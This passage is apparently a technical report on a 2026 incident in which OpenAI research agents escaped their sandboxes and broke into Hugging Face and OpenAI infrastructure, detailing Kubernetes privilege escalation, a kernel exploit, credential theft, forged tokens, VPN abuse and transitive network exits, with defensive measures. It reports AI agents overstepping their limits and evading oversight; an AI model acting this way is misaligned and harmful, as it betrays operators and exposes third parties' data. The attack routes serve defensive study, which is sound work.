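| Privileged | Almost all of root's powers on the node, including access to its devices |
| Host path | A chosen folder on the node's disk, which can be the whole disk |
| Host process access | A view of every process on the node |
| Host network | The node's own network connections, including services that accept only local requests |

Bishop Fox's *Bad Pods*, written by a penetration tester, notes that administrators do not always understand what each of these settings allows. It describes an attacker who can create pods in a cluster that does not check these settings as being in "easy mode". The attacker requests a privileged pod with access to the node, and Kubernetes starts it. In such a cluster, permission to create pods is equivalent to root on the nodes, though it may look routine in a list of permissions.

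An attacker can also use the kubelet, the agent that runs on every node and starts its containers. The kubelet lets authorised users run commands inside those containers, mainly for debugging. Anyone with access to this function can enter a privileged pod that is already running, without creating a new one.

### How agents reached nodes at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI, on 11 July an agent controlling a dataset worker requested a Kubernetes token and used access to the kubelet to get into a privileged workload. From there it entered the node's own namespaces and became root. Early the next day, another agent created a privileged pod in a separate but connected cluster. The pod had its host node's disk mounted and could access that node's network and processes. The agents had administrative or node-level access in several clusters less than 13 hours after they first ran code in a single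 pod.

Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* summarises Hugging Face's technical timeline and describes a slightly different route. The agent collected the node's credentials from the instance metadata service and used them to identify itself to the cluster as that node. The cluster's storage driver had a role that could create pods anywhere, and no rule blocked privileged pods or pods that mounted the node's disk. The agent created such a pod, escaped to the node and spread to eleven nodes in all.

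The two accounts probably describe parts of the same method, or attempts by different agents. When a GPT-5.6 Sol agent tried a node's credentials, it could read information about that node and its pod, but the cluster denied its wider requests, so the node's identity was not enough to take over the cluster. But Kubernetes normally lets a node request tokens for the pods it runs, and a storage driver usually runs on every node. Elastic lists token requests for storage-driver identities among the events in Hugging Face's timeline, which would explain how an agent moved from the node's limited rights to the driver's much broader ones.

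The figure of eleven nodes is consistent with OpenAI's report of "at least one production node". It is probably the better estimate because it comes from Hugging Face's own investigation.

Trinh and Nguyen's *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (2023) described a route from a pod's permissions to control of a whole cluster three years before the Hugging Face attack. In an August 2026 update, they call it the "exact path" used in the attack. That fits Hatagale's account well but OpenAI's less well, since entering an existing privileged workload is not the same as creating one.

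Hugging Face was not unusual in having an add-on with broad permissions. In *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Avrahami (2022) examined eight Kubernetes platforms and networking add-ons. Six of them placed pods on every node with permissions that would let an attacker who escaped one container extend that access to the cluster. Five of the six had fixed the problem by the time of the talk, but Avrahami warned that countless other add-ons existed.

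Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends removing permissions an add-on doesn't need, moving its privileged functions elsewhere and restricting what it can create. For storage, moving functions is often the most useful measure. A storage driver needs special access to a node to attach a disk there, but a central controller kept away from the untrusted workers can make the decisions that affect the whole cluster.

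### The kernel flaw used at OpenAI

The escape at OpenAI on 19 July depended on a flaw in the Linux kernel. Agents could already run code in a container belonging to Artifactory. They checked the version of the kernel beneath it, found that it had a recently published vulnerability, CVE-2026-53362, and downloaded an existing exploit. They adapted the exploit to the machine and had root on the node by 15:59 UTC. They then moved through the connected environment and became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster.

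SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-53362* describes the flaw as an out-of-bounds write in the kernel's IPv6 code. When the kernel assembled certain large messages, it reserved too little space for part of the data and wrote past the end of that space. An ordinary user could trigger this and corrupt the kernel's memory.

The flaw became public on 4 July, 15 days before the agents used it, according to SIRP's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026). The Linux project's description calls it "resolved", so a fix to the source code already existed. AhnLab's *Linux Kernel Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53362)* lists the long-lived 6.1 branch among the affected versions. OpenAI does not explain why the node lacked the fix, but a company that relies on a cloud provider's version of Linux may have to wait for the provider to release it.

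The published ratings differed on how urgent the flaw was. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-53362* lists a high severity score of 7.8 but only 1% on EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. An operator who patched in order of EPSS scores would have reached this flaw late. So would one who waited for official confirmation, because CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August, 39 days after the agents used it. The deadline for addressing it was three days later, according to AI Analytics' *CVE-2026-53362* (2026).

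The severity score also assumes that the attacker can already run code on the machine. That condition rules out most strangers on an office computer, but far fewer on a machine-learning platform, where running other people's code may be the purpose of the service. For nodes that run untrusted code, operators should treat a local kernel flaw almost as urgently as one that attackers can reach over a network.

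### Flaws in GPU support software

Machine-learning containers often need a graphics processor (GPU), and the software that connects them to it gives attackers another route. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit makes the GPU and its driver available inside a container. It does this by running small programs called hooks on the node, with high privileges, as the container starts.

CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in some of these hooks. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) rates it critical, with a score of 9.0, and classifies it as an untrusted search path, meaning that a program looks for code in a place an attacker can influence. Here, a malicious container image could influence a hook that ran outside the container's isolation. The security company Wiz found the flaw and named it NVIDIAScape. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) reports that it could give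 an attacker root on the node and that it affected every toolkit version up to 1.17.7.

The toolkit had a second, similar flaw. liyajie (2025), in *CVE-2025-23267*, describes a hook that could follow a misleading link in a crafted image, which might also let an attacker escape the container. Version 1.17.8 fixed both flaws, according to Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* shows that CISA had recorded no exploitation of the first flaw as of its assessment on 18 July 2025.

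Services that rent out GPUs faced the greatest risk because they let strangers choose the container image. A dataset worker normally runs an image the platform chose, so an uploader would first need another way to supply one, such as poisoning an image cache. System call filters inside the container offered little protection because the vulnerable code ran outside it.

### What patches and settings would have prevented

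None of the published accounts describes a new zero-day in either escalation to a node. At OpenAI, an updated kernel would have made the agents' exploit fail. They would still have controlled Artifactory, which they had entered by other means, and they might have looked for another kernel flaw. But they would have had to find one, whereas on 19 July they only had to adapt someone else's published exploit.

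Installing a kernel update usually means restarting the node, which interrupts any training job on it, including one that has been running for weeks. That is a good reason to put package proxies and dataset workers on nodes that don't run training jobs. Kubernetes can move the proxy and worker pods to another machine during a restart, so operators have little reason to postpone updates on those nodes.

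There was no node-level flaw to patch at Hugging Face. A narrower role for the storage driver would have prevented it from creating pods across the cluster, and blocking workers from the metadata service would have cut off the credentials that Hatagale describes. The agents might then have tried a kernel exploit instead. CVE-2026-53362 had been public for a week by 11 July, but nothing indicates whether Hugging Face's nodes were vulnerable to it.

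Configuration could have helped at OpenAI too. The kernel flaw was in code for sending IPv6 data, so a system call filter that stopped the container from opening IPv6 connections would probably have blocked the exploit. Few operators would think of that restriction before the flaw became public, but it is a useful temporary measure for anyone who does not need IPv6 and is waiting for a kernel update.

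### Rules that refuse dangerous pods

Kubernetes can check a pod's settings before accepting it, a step called admission control. Kubernetes's Pod Security Standards define three levels. "Privileged" allows everything. "Baseline" refuses privileged pods, folders mounted from the node's disk, and access to the node's processes or network. "Restricted" also requires programs to run without root, give up nearly all special privileges, and use a system call filter.

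An administrator chooses a level for each Kubernetes namespace, a named division of a cluster that is unrelated to the kernel's namespaces. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* demonstrates that Kubernetes refuses a privileged pod once the namespace enforces the baseline level. The lesson argues that human reviewers will eventually miss a privileged pod, and that a supplier's request for privileged access should prompt a security review. Both points are sensible, because many add-ons ask for more access than they need.

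The baseline level would have blocked the pod that Hatagale describes only if it covered the namespace where the agent created the pod. Administrators usually exempt the namespaces of storage drivers and similar add-ons, which need the access that baseline forbids. Someone who can create pods in any namespace can choose an exempt one, so the storage driver's broad role also needed correcting.

Admission rules have two other gaps. They check new pods, so they would not have stopped the agent that, by OpenAI's account, used the kubelet to enter a privileged pod that was already running. A cluster administrator can also change the rules. The agents became administrators of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July and then created a privileged pod that mounted a node's disk. An admission rule would only have delayed them by then.

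Strict rules can break legitimate services. Kubo's *We Enabled Restricted and ServiceLB Died* (2026) describes a team that applied the restricted level to K3s, a small version of Kubernetes. The change disabled the built-in component that directs outside traffic to services, without any obvious error. Kubernetes can record or warn about violations without refusing the pod, and administrators should start with this setting to find out what a rule would break. A dataset worker should be one of the easier cases, because reading a file and writing a table don't require root.

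Operators who need more detailed rules can add a separate policy tool. CNCF's *Extending Kubernetes policy enforcement to runtime security for AI workloads* (2026) describes one, Kyverno, as widely used. Kubewarden, another policy tool, can stop containers from seeing each other's processes. These tools need updates too, and a Kubewarden release in August 2026 fixed a vulnerability. Hugging Face added stricter admission controls after the intrusion but did not specify the rules.

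### Stronger boundaries around untrusted code

Admission rules cannot protect a node from a flaw in the kernel that its containers share. An operator can reduce that risk by limiting the privileges of root inside a container, placing another kernel between containers and the node's kernel, or giving each workload its own kernel.

User namespaces translate user IDs, so that a process with root inside the container counts as an ordinary user on the node. If the process gets out through a misconfigured folder, it cannot change files that belong to the node's root. The translation slows the container very little. But the container still makes its system calls to the node's kernel, and an attacker who corrupts that kernel's memory can bypass the translation. User namespaces would probably not have stopped the exploit used at OpenAI.

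gVisor, an open-source project from Google, places a second kernel between the program and the node. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. It makes only a limited set of calls to the node's kernel. gVisor normally uses its own networking code too, so an attacker inside it probably could not have reached the faulty IPv6 function. They would have had to find a flaw in gVisor first.

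Intercepting system calls takes time. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin measured gVisor in 2019 and found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that opening a file could take 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since changed how it opens files, so the second figure probably doesn't reflect current versions. A program that unpacks thousands of small files can still slow down a lot, while one that mostly calculates loses little speed.

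A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. Software called a hypervisor controls its access to the real machine. The guest kernel handles ordinary system calls, and the hypervisor intervenes mainly when the guest needs a disk, the network or another device. An attacker who used CVE-2026-53362 inside a virtual machine would take over the guest kernel but would still have to escape the hypervisor to reach the node.

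Micro virtual machines leave out most of the simulated hardware, so they start quickly and give an attacker less code to target. Amazon built Firecracker, a system of this kind, to run many customers' programs on the same machines. Its engineers reported in 2020 that a virtual machine could start running a program in about 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MB of memory, not counting what the guest used. That delay would add little to a dataset preview that takes several seconds to prepare. Kata Containers runs pods inside lightweight virtual machines, using Firecracker or another hypervisor, so Kubernetes users can keep their existing container images.

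| Boundary | What it intercepts | Effect on an exploit for CVE-2026-53362 | GPU access |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespaces | Nothing, but they translate user numbers | Still reaches the node's kernel | Same as an ordinary container |
| gVisor | System calls | Probably cannot reach the faulty code | Passes requests to the node's GPU driver |
| Micro virtual machine | Use of hardware | Takes over the guest kernel only | Needs a GPU assigned to the virtual machine |

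GPUs weaken or complicate the stronger isolation options. gVisor has to pass many GPU requests to the driver in the node's kernel, so an attacker may still be able to exploit a flaw in that driver. A virtual machine can run its own driver, but the operator usually has to assign it a whole GPU or a fixed part of one, which makes sharing less efficient. Firecracker's designers originally left out support for attaching physical devices, so platforms that need GPUs have generally used Kata with a different hypervisor. A virtual machine protects the node from flaws like NVIDIAScape only if the toolkit's hooks run inside the virtual machine.

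Much of the riskiest work described so far needs no GPU. A CPU is enough to preview a dataset, convert a pickled model to Safetensors or run a package proxy. Operators can put these jobs in micro virtual machines first and deal separately with GPU workloads, which are harder to isolate.

### OpenAI's move to micro virtual machines

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in its research container service to run in a micro virtual machine. In the longer term, it plans to keep the requirement for high-risk or untrusted code that its models write or run. OpenAI has not named the product it chose or published how much the virtual machines slow workloads.

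The change greatly reduces what an agent can gain from a kernel flaw in its own sandbox. It would not by itself have prevented the escape of 19 July, because the agents started from the container of Artifactory, a supporting service. Isolating only the agents leaves the node beneath such a service exposed. OpenAI says it is now isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that its sandboxes can still reach.

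A virtual machine also doesn't block network connections that its operator allows. Some of OpenAI's sandboxes already ran inside virtual machines before the change, including the one whose agent got out through Artifactory on 9 July. OpenAI does not report that this agent escaped to the physical computer. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames the design for giving every agent access to a shared component with a network connection. That criticism would apply equally to agents in micro virtual machines.

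The same limit applied at Modal, the cloud service hosting the outside application that the agents used as a launching point. An agent gained root inside a customer's container there, but Modal reports that its platform and isolation held. The agents did not need to break either one, because root inside one container with internet access was enough to launch the attack on Hugging Face.

A virtual machine also does not protect production tokens stored inside it with a dataset worker, because an attacker who takes over the worker can use them without escaping. The HDF5 file disclosure at Hugging Face would have worked in a virtual machine too, because it did not need to cross the boundary around the worker.

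## Which credentials a compromised worker can reach, and how to leave it fewer

Once attackers control a worker, how far they get depends largely on the credentials they find there. OpenAI's agents needed software flaws to enter Hugging Face's dataset workers, but after that they mostly used valid passwords, keys and tokens. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) divides the attack into twelve steps and counts ten of them as reads. That count is generous, because the twelve steps include the malicious upload and the template attack that ran code. Delinea also sells tools for managing credentials, which gives it a reason to emphasize them. But it is right on its main point, that the agents didn't have to guess a password or break a login check.

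### Where credentials lie and what they open

| Place | What an attacker finds | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Passwords and keys that the program received when it started | The databases, storage and other services the program uses |
| A file in the pod | The service-account token | Whatever the account's role allows in the cluster |
| Instance metadata service | Temporary credentials for the node | Some cloud services, and the cluster under the node's identity |
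| Kubernetes Secrets | Passwords and keys stored for programs in the cluster | Many separate systems, often outside the cluster |
| Wherever a service keeps its token-signing key | A private key | Any account whose tokens the key can sign |
| Public datasets, code and logs | Tokens that someone published by mistake | The token owner's account |

Operators often put passwords in environment variables because almost any program can read them there. But an attacker who can read a process's environment gets every password in it, usually without leaving a record, and the passwords work until someone changes them. At Hugging Face, the workers' environment held cloud keys and a fixed password for the dataset service's internal database.

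Kubernetes puts a service-account token in every pod by default, even if the program never needs to contact the cluster. The account's role lists the actions the token allows.

A Kubernetes Secret is a record that stores passwords or keys for the cluster's programs. Anyone whose role allows reading a Secret can see its contents. Permission to create pods can also be enough, because a new pod can request any Secret in its namespace.

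### Tokens that users had already leaked

The agents had working Hugging Face credentials before they attacked a worker. On 10 July 2026, an agent found 14 user tokens in one public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the hub. OpenAI does not explain how the tokens got there. People often build datasets from scraped code or logs and may not notice that these contain someone else's token.

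Agents in an unrelated research job had done something similar on 26 May. They found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository, and one agent set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face's app-hosting service.

Anyone can open a free Hugging Face account, so a person gains little from using a leaked token to upload a dataset. An automated program gains more, because sign-up pages are often designed to keep programs out. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation, found that agents tried to build CAPTCHA solvers to register accounts. A leaked token can also give access to the owner's private files.

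The agents then leaked credentials. They hid parts of their programs in public shortened web links, and Swarm traces reassembled more than 80,000 of these payloads. The payloads included Hugging Face keys, and the links were still public more than two months after the attack. Hugging Face says it revoked the keys in July. Otherwise, anyone who found the links could have used the keys.

A hub can scan uploads for tokens before publishing them. This works best for the hub's own tokens, because the hub's operator knows their format and can revoke a live one immediately. Revoking the token is better than just rejecting the upload, since the token may already be public elsewhere and may not belong to the uploader. For other companies' tokens, the operator can only warn the uploader or the company that issued the token.

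Scanners also miss tokens in compressed or encoded data. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs from the July attack recovered only 25% of the secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic. Accidental leaks are easier to find, but the scanner still has to unpack formats such as Parquet.

### From one worker to dozens of listed clusters

The escalation at Hugging Face is easiest to follow as a graph whose points are systems joined by arrows. An arrow runs from one system to another if someone who controls the first can find a credential that opens the second. An attacker can reach any system that a chain of arrows leads to from the one they already control.

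| From | Credential | To |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset worker | Storage keys in the environment | A cloud storage bucket |
| Dataset worker | Fixed password in the environment | The dataset service's internal database |
| Dataset worker | Service-account token | A Secret containing the connector credential |
| That Secret | Connector credential | A list of about 54 cluster destinations, and administrator rights on some clusters |
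| Cluster Secrets | VPN key | The company's internal network |
| Cluster Secrets | Token-signing key | Private files on the hub |
| Internal network | Source-code key | Private code repositories |

Hugging Face managed access to its clusters through an internal tool, which used a connector to reach each cluster. The connector's credential probably did the most damage. The company used the same credential for several clusters and put it in system:masters, a built-in Kubernetes group that ordinary role rules cannot restrict, so anyone who had it could act as an administrator on all of those clusters.

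The figure of 54 is the number of destinations the tool listed, not the number of clusters the agents controlled. Delinea reports that an agent gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second and the agents reached most of the clusters that shared the setting. OpenAI describes the access at this stage as administrator-equivalent, but says the agent used it only to take a read-only inventory.

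The accounts also differ on how the agents obtained the connector credential. OpenAI says an agent read it with a worker's service-account token shortly before midnight on 11 July. In Delinea's reading of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents first gained root on a node and obtained stronger tokens, then read a single Secret containing 136 keys, including the connector credential and the VPN key. Different agents may have used both routes. If so, narrowing the worker's own role would have closed only the first.

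Kubernetes cannot restrict a reader to part of a Secret, so one permission exposed all 136 keys. Splitting them among many Secrets would have let Hugging Face give each program only the keys it used. This would not have helped against an attacker who could read every Secret in the cluster.

A VPN (virtual private network) lets remote machines join a company's internal network. Tailscale (2026), which makes the VPN that Hugging Face used, says the stolen key was reusable and that agents used it to enroll 181 devices over several days. The key was meant for automated test machines, and each new device received the same access as those machines. According to OpenAI, the agents used the VPN to get around network protections on the company's code repositories.

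On 13 July agents changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request and started the repository's automated tests. Nobody merged the change, and it did not reach any release. Agents also obtained credentials for several cloud environments and the company's Slack. Swarm traces found that they searched Slack for information about their test.

With the signing key, the agents could issue their own identity tokens. Delinea repeats Hugging Face's finding that the agents used these forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. But OpenAI's later report describes an agent using one to download a 731 MB private file of CyberGym material from a user's account, so the agents probably used the tokens for more than Hugging Face had first established.

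The agents took nearly 13 hours to go from running code in one pod to gaining administrative access across several clusters, according to published times from Hugging Face's timeline. Delinea reports that an agent read its pod's service-account token at 10:10 UTC on 11 July. Everywan reports that the agents gained root access to a node at 19:53, 9 hours 43 minutes later, and got the list of clusters at 22:43, after only another 2 hours 50 minutes. Defenders had much less time to react once the agents held strong credentials.

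After agents became administrators of a cluster at OpenAI on 19 July, they obtained tokens for its secrets manager, cloud identity service and build system. They used these tokens to create public load balancers, which direct internet traffic to internal machines and may have exposed some of OpenAI's research services. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025) showed that a container escape at the cloud provider DigitalOcean could give an attacker access to strong Kubernetes credentials, customer secrets, source code and models. The companies involved have since fixed the flaws behind that attack.

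### The node credential that opened almost nothing

One GPT-5.6 Sol agent got much less from its stolen credentials. With a node's temporary credentials, it could read information only about that node and its own pod, and the cluster denied its requests to list other resources or read Secrets.

The refusal came from a standard Kubernetes restriction that limits each node to the information it needs for its own pods. It worked immediately, without anyone having to notice the attack. Narrow permissions are especially useful against automated attackers because they take effect no matter how fast the attackers work.

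The restriction doesn't always stop an attacker in one pod from getting the token of a more privileged pod on the same node. In 2023 Trinh and Nguyen tested it on a cluster with one node and two pods, one with minimal permissions and the other with full administrator rights. From the weaker pod they took on the node's identity and requested the stronger pod's token. The cluster rejected their first request because it wasn't tied to a particular pod. When they added the pod's details, which the node was allowed to read, they received the token and had full control of the cluster.

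A node's credentials can therefore give as much access as the most privileged pod on that node has. According to Hugging Face's timeline, agents obtained storage-driver tokens this way, and the tokens were valid for 24 hours. OpenAI does not say whether the GPT-5.6 Sol agent tried this.

Operators assessing a permission should therefore consider which other credentials it can be used to obtain. Trinh and Nguyen recommend running untrusted services on different nodes from sensitive pods. Add-ons that run on every node still need narrow roles, because they also run on the nodes that host untrusted services.

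Permissions also stopped the agents elsewhere. According to Delinea, Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys. The node's cloud role blocked every attempt to change cloud resources. The agents had marked the destructive requests as dry runs, which test whether a change would succeed without making it, so broader permissions alone would not have led to damage in this case. An attacker intending harm could have sent the same requests without the dry-run setting.

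The agents could read the internal database. Hugging Face found no changes to it and no sign of bulk copying in its network logs, but Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this does not mean nothing left the environment.

### Wiz's 2024 attack on the inference service

In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz had used much of the same route against a different Hugging Face service. They uploaded a private pickled model containing their own code and ran it on the inference service. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked dangerous ones, but the service still loaded them.

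The code ran in a pod that could reach the metadata service, so the researchers could obtain the node's identity. They needed the cluster's name to use it. After a few wrong guesses, they found the name in the labels on the cluster's machines, which the node's default cloud permissions let them look up. They could then list all the pods in the cluster and read the Secrets associated with their own pod, which let them move further into the cluster. Wiz warned that an attacker might have reached other customers' data.

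The GPT-5.6 Sol agent could not read Secrets with the same kind of identity. The results may not conflict, because Kubernetes lets a node read the Secrets its own pods use. Wiz requested Secrets tied to its pod, while the agent may have requested others.

Wiz found another problem in Spaces, the hub's app-hosting service. While Hugging Face built an app, the app's author could run code that contacted an internal registry of container images. The registry also served other customers, and the researchers could have downloaded or replaced any image on it. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries. The login would also have to limit each build to its own images, or any customer could still download or replace the others' images.

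Wiz advised Hugging Face to block pods from the metadata service. According to noze, Hugging Face did this across the cluster only after the July 2026 attack. It may have blocked access earlier for the inference service, but its dataset workers could still reach the metadata service two years after Wiz's advice. When researchers report a weakness like this, the operator needs to check every service that handles strangers' files.

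### Counting what one pod can reach

An invented example shows how much a worker's permissions matter. A platform has 11 systems that an attacker might want: a job database, a file store, a publishing service, five clusters, an internal network, a chat service and a code host. The attacker controls one dataset worker in the first cluster.

With broad permissions, the worker's environment contains passwords for the database, the file store and the publishing service. The worker's service-account token can read every Secret in the first cluster. Those Secrets contain copies of the three passwords, a connector credential for all five clusters, and keys for the internal network, the chat service and the code host. The code host accepts connections only from the internal network.

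The attacker can reach three systems with the passwords in the environment and seven more with the Secrets (the five clusters, the internal network and the chat service). From the internal network, the attacker can also reach the code host, for a total of 11 systems.

Under narrow permissions, the worker has no passwords in its environment, no service-account token and no access to the metadata service. For each job, a trusted process gives it a credential that can read one dataset in the file store and write to one output folder. The credential expires after 15 minutes. The trusted process updates the database and publishes the results itself. The attacker can now reach only a small part of the file store.

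| Set-up | Systems reachable |
|---|---|
| Broad permissions | 11 |
| Broad, but with no passwords in the environment | 11 |
| Broad, but with a separate connector credential in each cluster | 7 |
| Broad, but the worker's token cannot read Secrets | 3 |
| Narrow permissions | 1 |

Clearing the environment doesn't reduce the number of credentials a compromised worker can reach, because the worker can still read the same passwords in the Secrets. It would help only against an attacker who could read the environment but not use the token. An operator with time for one change should restrict the worker's access to Secrets.

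These totals assume the attacker stays inside the pod. An attacker who escapes to a node that also runs a pod with access to every Secret can again reach all 11 systems, however narrow the worker's own permissions are.

### Keeping stored secrets away from workers

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, which drew on the two companies' first announcements, recommended least privilege and short-lived credentials. Details published later support that advice, but both measures take considerable work to apply.

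Moving a password from an environment variable to a file in the same pod achieves little, because a flaw that discloses one may also disclose the other. A central secrets manager helps staff control and replace secrets, but if it delivers them through the environment, a compromised worker can still read them. Hugging Face had already moved to such a manager, Infisical, partly because it had been managing secrets inconsistently across several clouds.

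A better method is to keep the credential out of the worker. The worker sends its request to a separate proxy, which adds the credential and forwards the request. Tailscale says that its product of this kind, fully deployed, would have prevented the agents from reading the 136 keys. That is plausible, but only if Hugging Face had moved all those keys behind the proxy. The proxy would also become a valuable target, and it would need to limit what each worker could request, because otherwise an attacker could use all the same systems through it without seeing a credential.

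### Narrow roles and blocked metadata access

Administrators can configure Kubernetes not to put a service-account token in pods that don't need one, such as a worker that only converts files and usually has no reason to contact the cluster. If a program does need access, its role should list the exact actions and objects. For example, permission to read one named Secret is much safer than permission to list them all. Administrators should be as careful about granting permission to issue tokens for other accounts as they are about granting permission to create pods.

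Narrowing a role can mean changing how a program works. In an update to their research, Trinh and Nguyen describe cert-manager, an add-on that obtains security certificates for websites. It had full permissions over pods, which an attacker could use to become a cluster administrator. It needed to create pods because one way of proving ownership of a website starts a temporary pod. Trinh and Nguyen recommend removing the permission and having the operator set up proof of ownership through domain-name records instead.

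On Amazon's cloud, operators can block most pods from the metadata service by limiting its replies to one network hop. A reply can then reach the node but not a pod behind it. Pods that use the node's own network can still reach the service, so operators also need to deny untrusted workers that setting. Operators can also block access with a firewall rule on each node. Trinh and Nguyen warn that either the hop limit or the firewall rule can break legitimate tools that use the service from inside a pod, such as Terraform, which sets up cloud resources.

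Delinea calls blocking access to the metadata service "the single highest-leverage cut in the whole chain", and it takes less work than redesigning how a platform handles credentials. But if OpenAI is right that a worker's own token could read the connector credential, a compromised worker could still have read it with the metadata service blocked.

### Short-lived credentials for each job

Workload identity replaces stored passwords with temporary proof of which program is requesting access. The cloud platform that started the machine or pod gives the program a signed statement of its identity. Another service checks the signature and grants limited access for a short time. Tailscale supports this for test machines, and says Hugging Face did not need to store a reusable VPN key.

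A stolen temporary credential soon stops working, but an attacker who still controls the program can get the next one. On Amazon's cloud, these credentials last at least 15 minutes, according to Delinea. The script that OpenAI's agents ran on workers checked for new commands every five seconds, so it could have checked 180 times in that time. Expiry mainly helps after the operator has removed the attacker, or when a credential leaks without giving the attacker control of the worker.

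It is therefore at least as important to limit each credential to one job. Agents at Hugging Face used a worker's credential to read rows from a private dataset. If the credential had covered only the dataset the worker was processing, they could not have used it to read anyone else's.

Services can also refuse credentials that arrive from an unexpected place. Delinea notes that the agents used Hugging Face node credentials from outside machines at two hosting companies. A rule that accepted those credentials only from Hugging Face's own network would have blocked these requests, but not any that the agents sent from the compromised workers.

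Temporary credentials require a service that issues them, and if that service fails, new jobs cannot start. Long conversions have to renew their credentials partway through, and developers must handle failed renewals. Tailscale says that systems for issuing temporary credentials take a lot of work to set up and maintain, and that people tend to skip security measures that require work. Operators can reduce the work by starting with the workers that open strangers' files.

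### Keeping signing keys out of the cluster's Secrets

A dataset worker should never be able to read a private key used to sign tokens. If the worker only checks tokens, it needs just the matching public key, which cannot create new ones. The private key can stay in a separate service or hardware device that signs tokens on request. The same arrangement works for a package proxy.

That service also needs to restrict who can request which tokens. If a dataset worker can request a token in any user's name, an attacker who controls the worker doesn't need to steal the key. A dataset service might have permission to request only read-only tokens for the datasets in its queue.

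Every login then depends on the signing service, so it has to be fast and reliable. Security chips can also cause problems. Tailscale can tie a device's key to one so that nobody can copy the key, but the company turned this off by default on Linux and Windows after some users' hardware had trouble with it.

### What least privilege cannot prevent

Even a worker with ideal permissions must be able to read the dataset it is processing. An attacker who controls the worker can falsify the preview and, if there is any way to send data out, copy the dataset. If the worker is reused for the next job, the attacker can do the same to another user's data. Starting each job in a new sandbox limits this risk.

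Permissions also depend on the software that checks them. In June, Artifactory accepted a forged token that gave an ordinary login administrator rights, so a carefully written role would not have helped. A kernel flaw can also expose the credentials of every pod on a node.

Finally, workers tend to accumulate permissions. Staff add access to fix an urgent problem and seldom have a reason to remove it, because nothing breaks when a program has more access than it needs. An operator can compare the permissions each worker holds with those it has used over the past few months and remove the rest. Some removals will break rare but legitimate tasks, so it makes sense to try them on a few workers first.

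## Network isolation and the shared services that weaken it

Network isolation limits which systems an attacker can contact, while restricting a worker's credentials limits which ones the attacker can log in to. Isolation usually relies on a firewall that blocks connections from the sandbox to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent on 9 July 2026, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, which had its own connection.

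### Direct and transitive access

A sandbox has direct internet access if it can open a connection to an outside address itself. It has transitive access if it can contact another machine that reaches the internet and get that machine to relay messages. The other machine may do this because of a flaw, as Artifactory did, or because it is designed to.

OpenAI describes WebCache as a service that gave some of its research workloads access to web content under central rules. On 26 May, agents used WebCache to send data as well as read it, which let them set up a web proxy on Hugging Face's app-hosting service. Five minutes later an agent used the proxy to send a Google search, and agents then set up a second proxy through the first.

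OpenAI mentions no flaw in WebCache in its account of that day. If a sandbox can send data to a site that runs other people's programs, it can reach whatever those programs can reach. A list of approved sites therefore has to exclude such sites or block uploads to them. Blocking uploads is only a partial solution. In July, agents got a public screenshot service to open a page they had written, run its code and return the results as a picture. That traffic could look like image downloads to a filter.

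In its first statement on the intrusion, on 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents had moved through the research environment until they reached a node with internet access. The later technical report describes a shorter route, in which Artifactory made the outside requests for the agents. Better barriers between nodes would not have blocked this shorter route.

### Listing the paths out of a sandbox

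An operator can find transitive paths with a fairly simple search:

1. List every address the sandbox can connect to. Include services that few people think of as exits, such as logging, file storage and the lookup of internet names.
2. For each service on the list, add every address that it can connect to.
3. Repeat this for each new service until the list stops growing.
4. Mark every chain that ends at the internet, or at an internal system the sandbox should not reach.

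The second step should cover everything the network lets a service contact, including anything the service's own settings block, because an attacker who takes over the service can ignore those settings. Firewall rules and connection logs are better evidence than an architecture diagram, which may show only the intended connections.

Suppose a sandbox has no direct internet access but can contact three services. One is a cloud interface, the address programs use to manage the machines and networks in a cloud account.

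| Service | What it can contact or change | How the sandbox could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | Public registries, and often any other outside address | A flaw makes the proxy accept a forbidden destination |
| Web cache | Approved websites | An approved site relays requests to other sites |
| Cloud interface | Firewall rules, machines and load balancers | A stolen token lets the sandbox create a new route |

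An attacker with a strong enough token can use the cloud interface to change the network itself. The interface is easy to overlook because it does not forward web traffic. OpenAI's agents used it on 19 July to create public load balancers. Outsiders who connect inwards through a load balancer can also receive data, so a search for ways data can leave has to include inbound connections.

Removing the package proxy from this example would leave two paths. The operator has to cut every path, either between the sandbox and the service or between the service and the internet.

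The list also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that gaps can arise from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Automated tests run from inside a sandbox can catch a path that has opened by accident, but they will usually miss one that depends on an undiscovered flaw. The list can include both kinds of path, so operators need to keep it up to date as well as run the tests.

### Four ways to supply packages

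Packages are the most common reason for giving a closed sandbox a network connection. There are four main designs, from the least to the most strict:

| Design | What happens when a job needs a package | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered live proxy | The proxy fetches it from a public registry if its rules allow | Exploratory work with unpredictable needs |
| Allowlisted mirror | An internal server supplies it if staff have approved it | Most routine training and testing |
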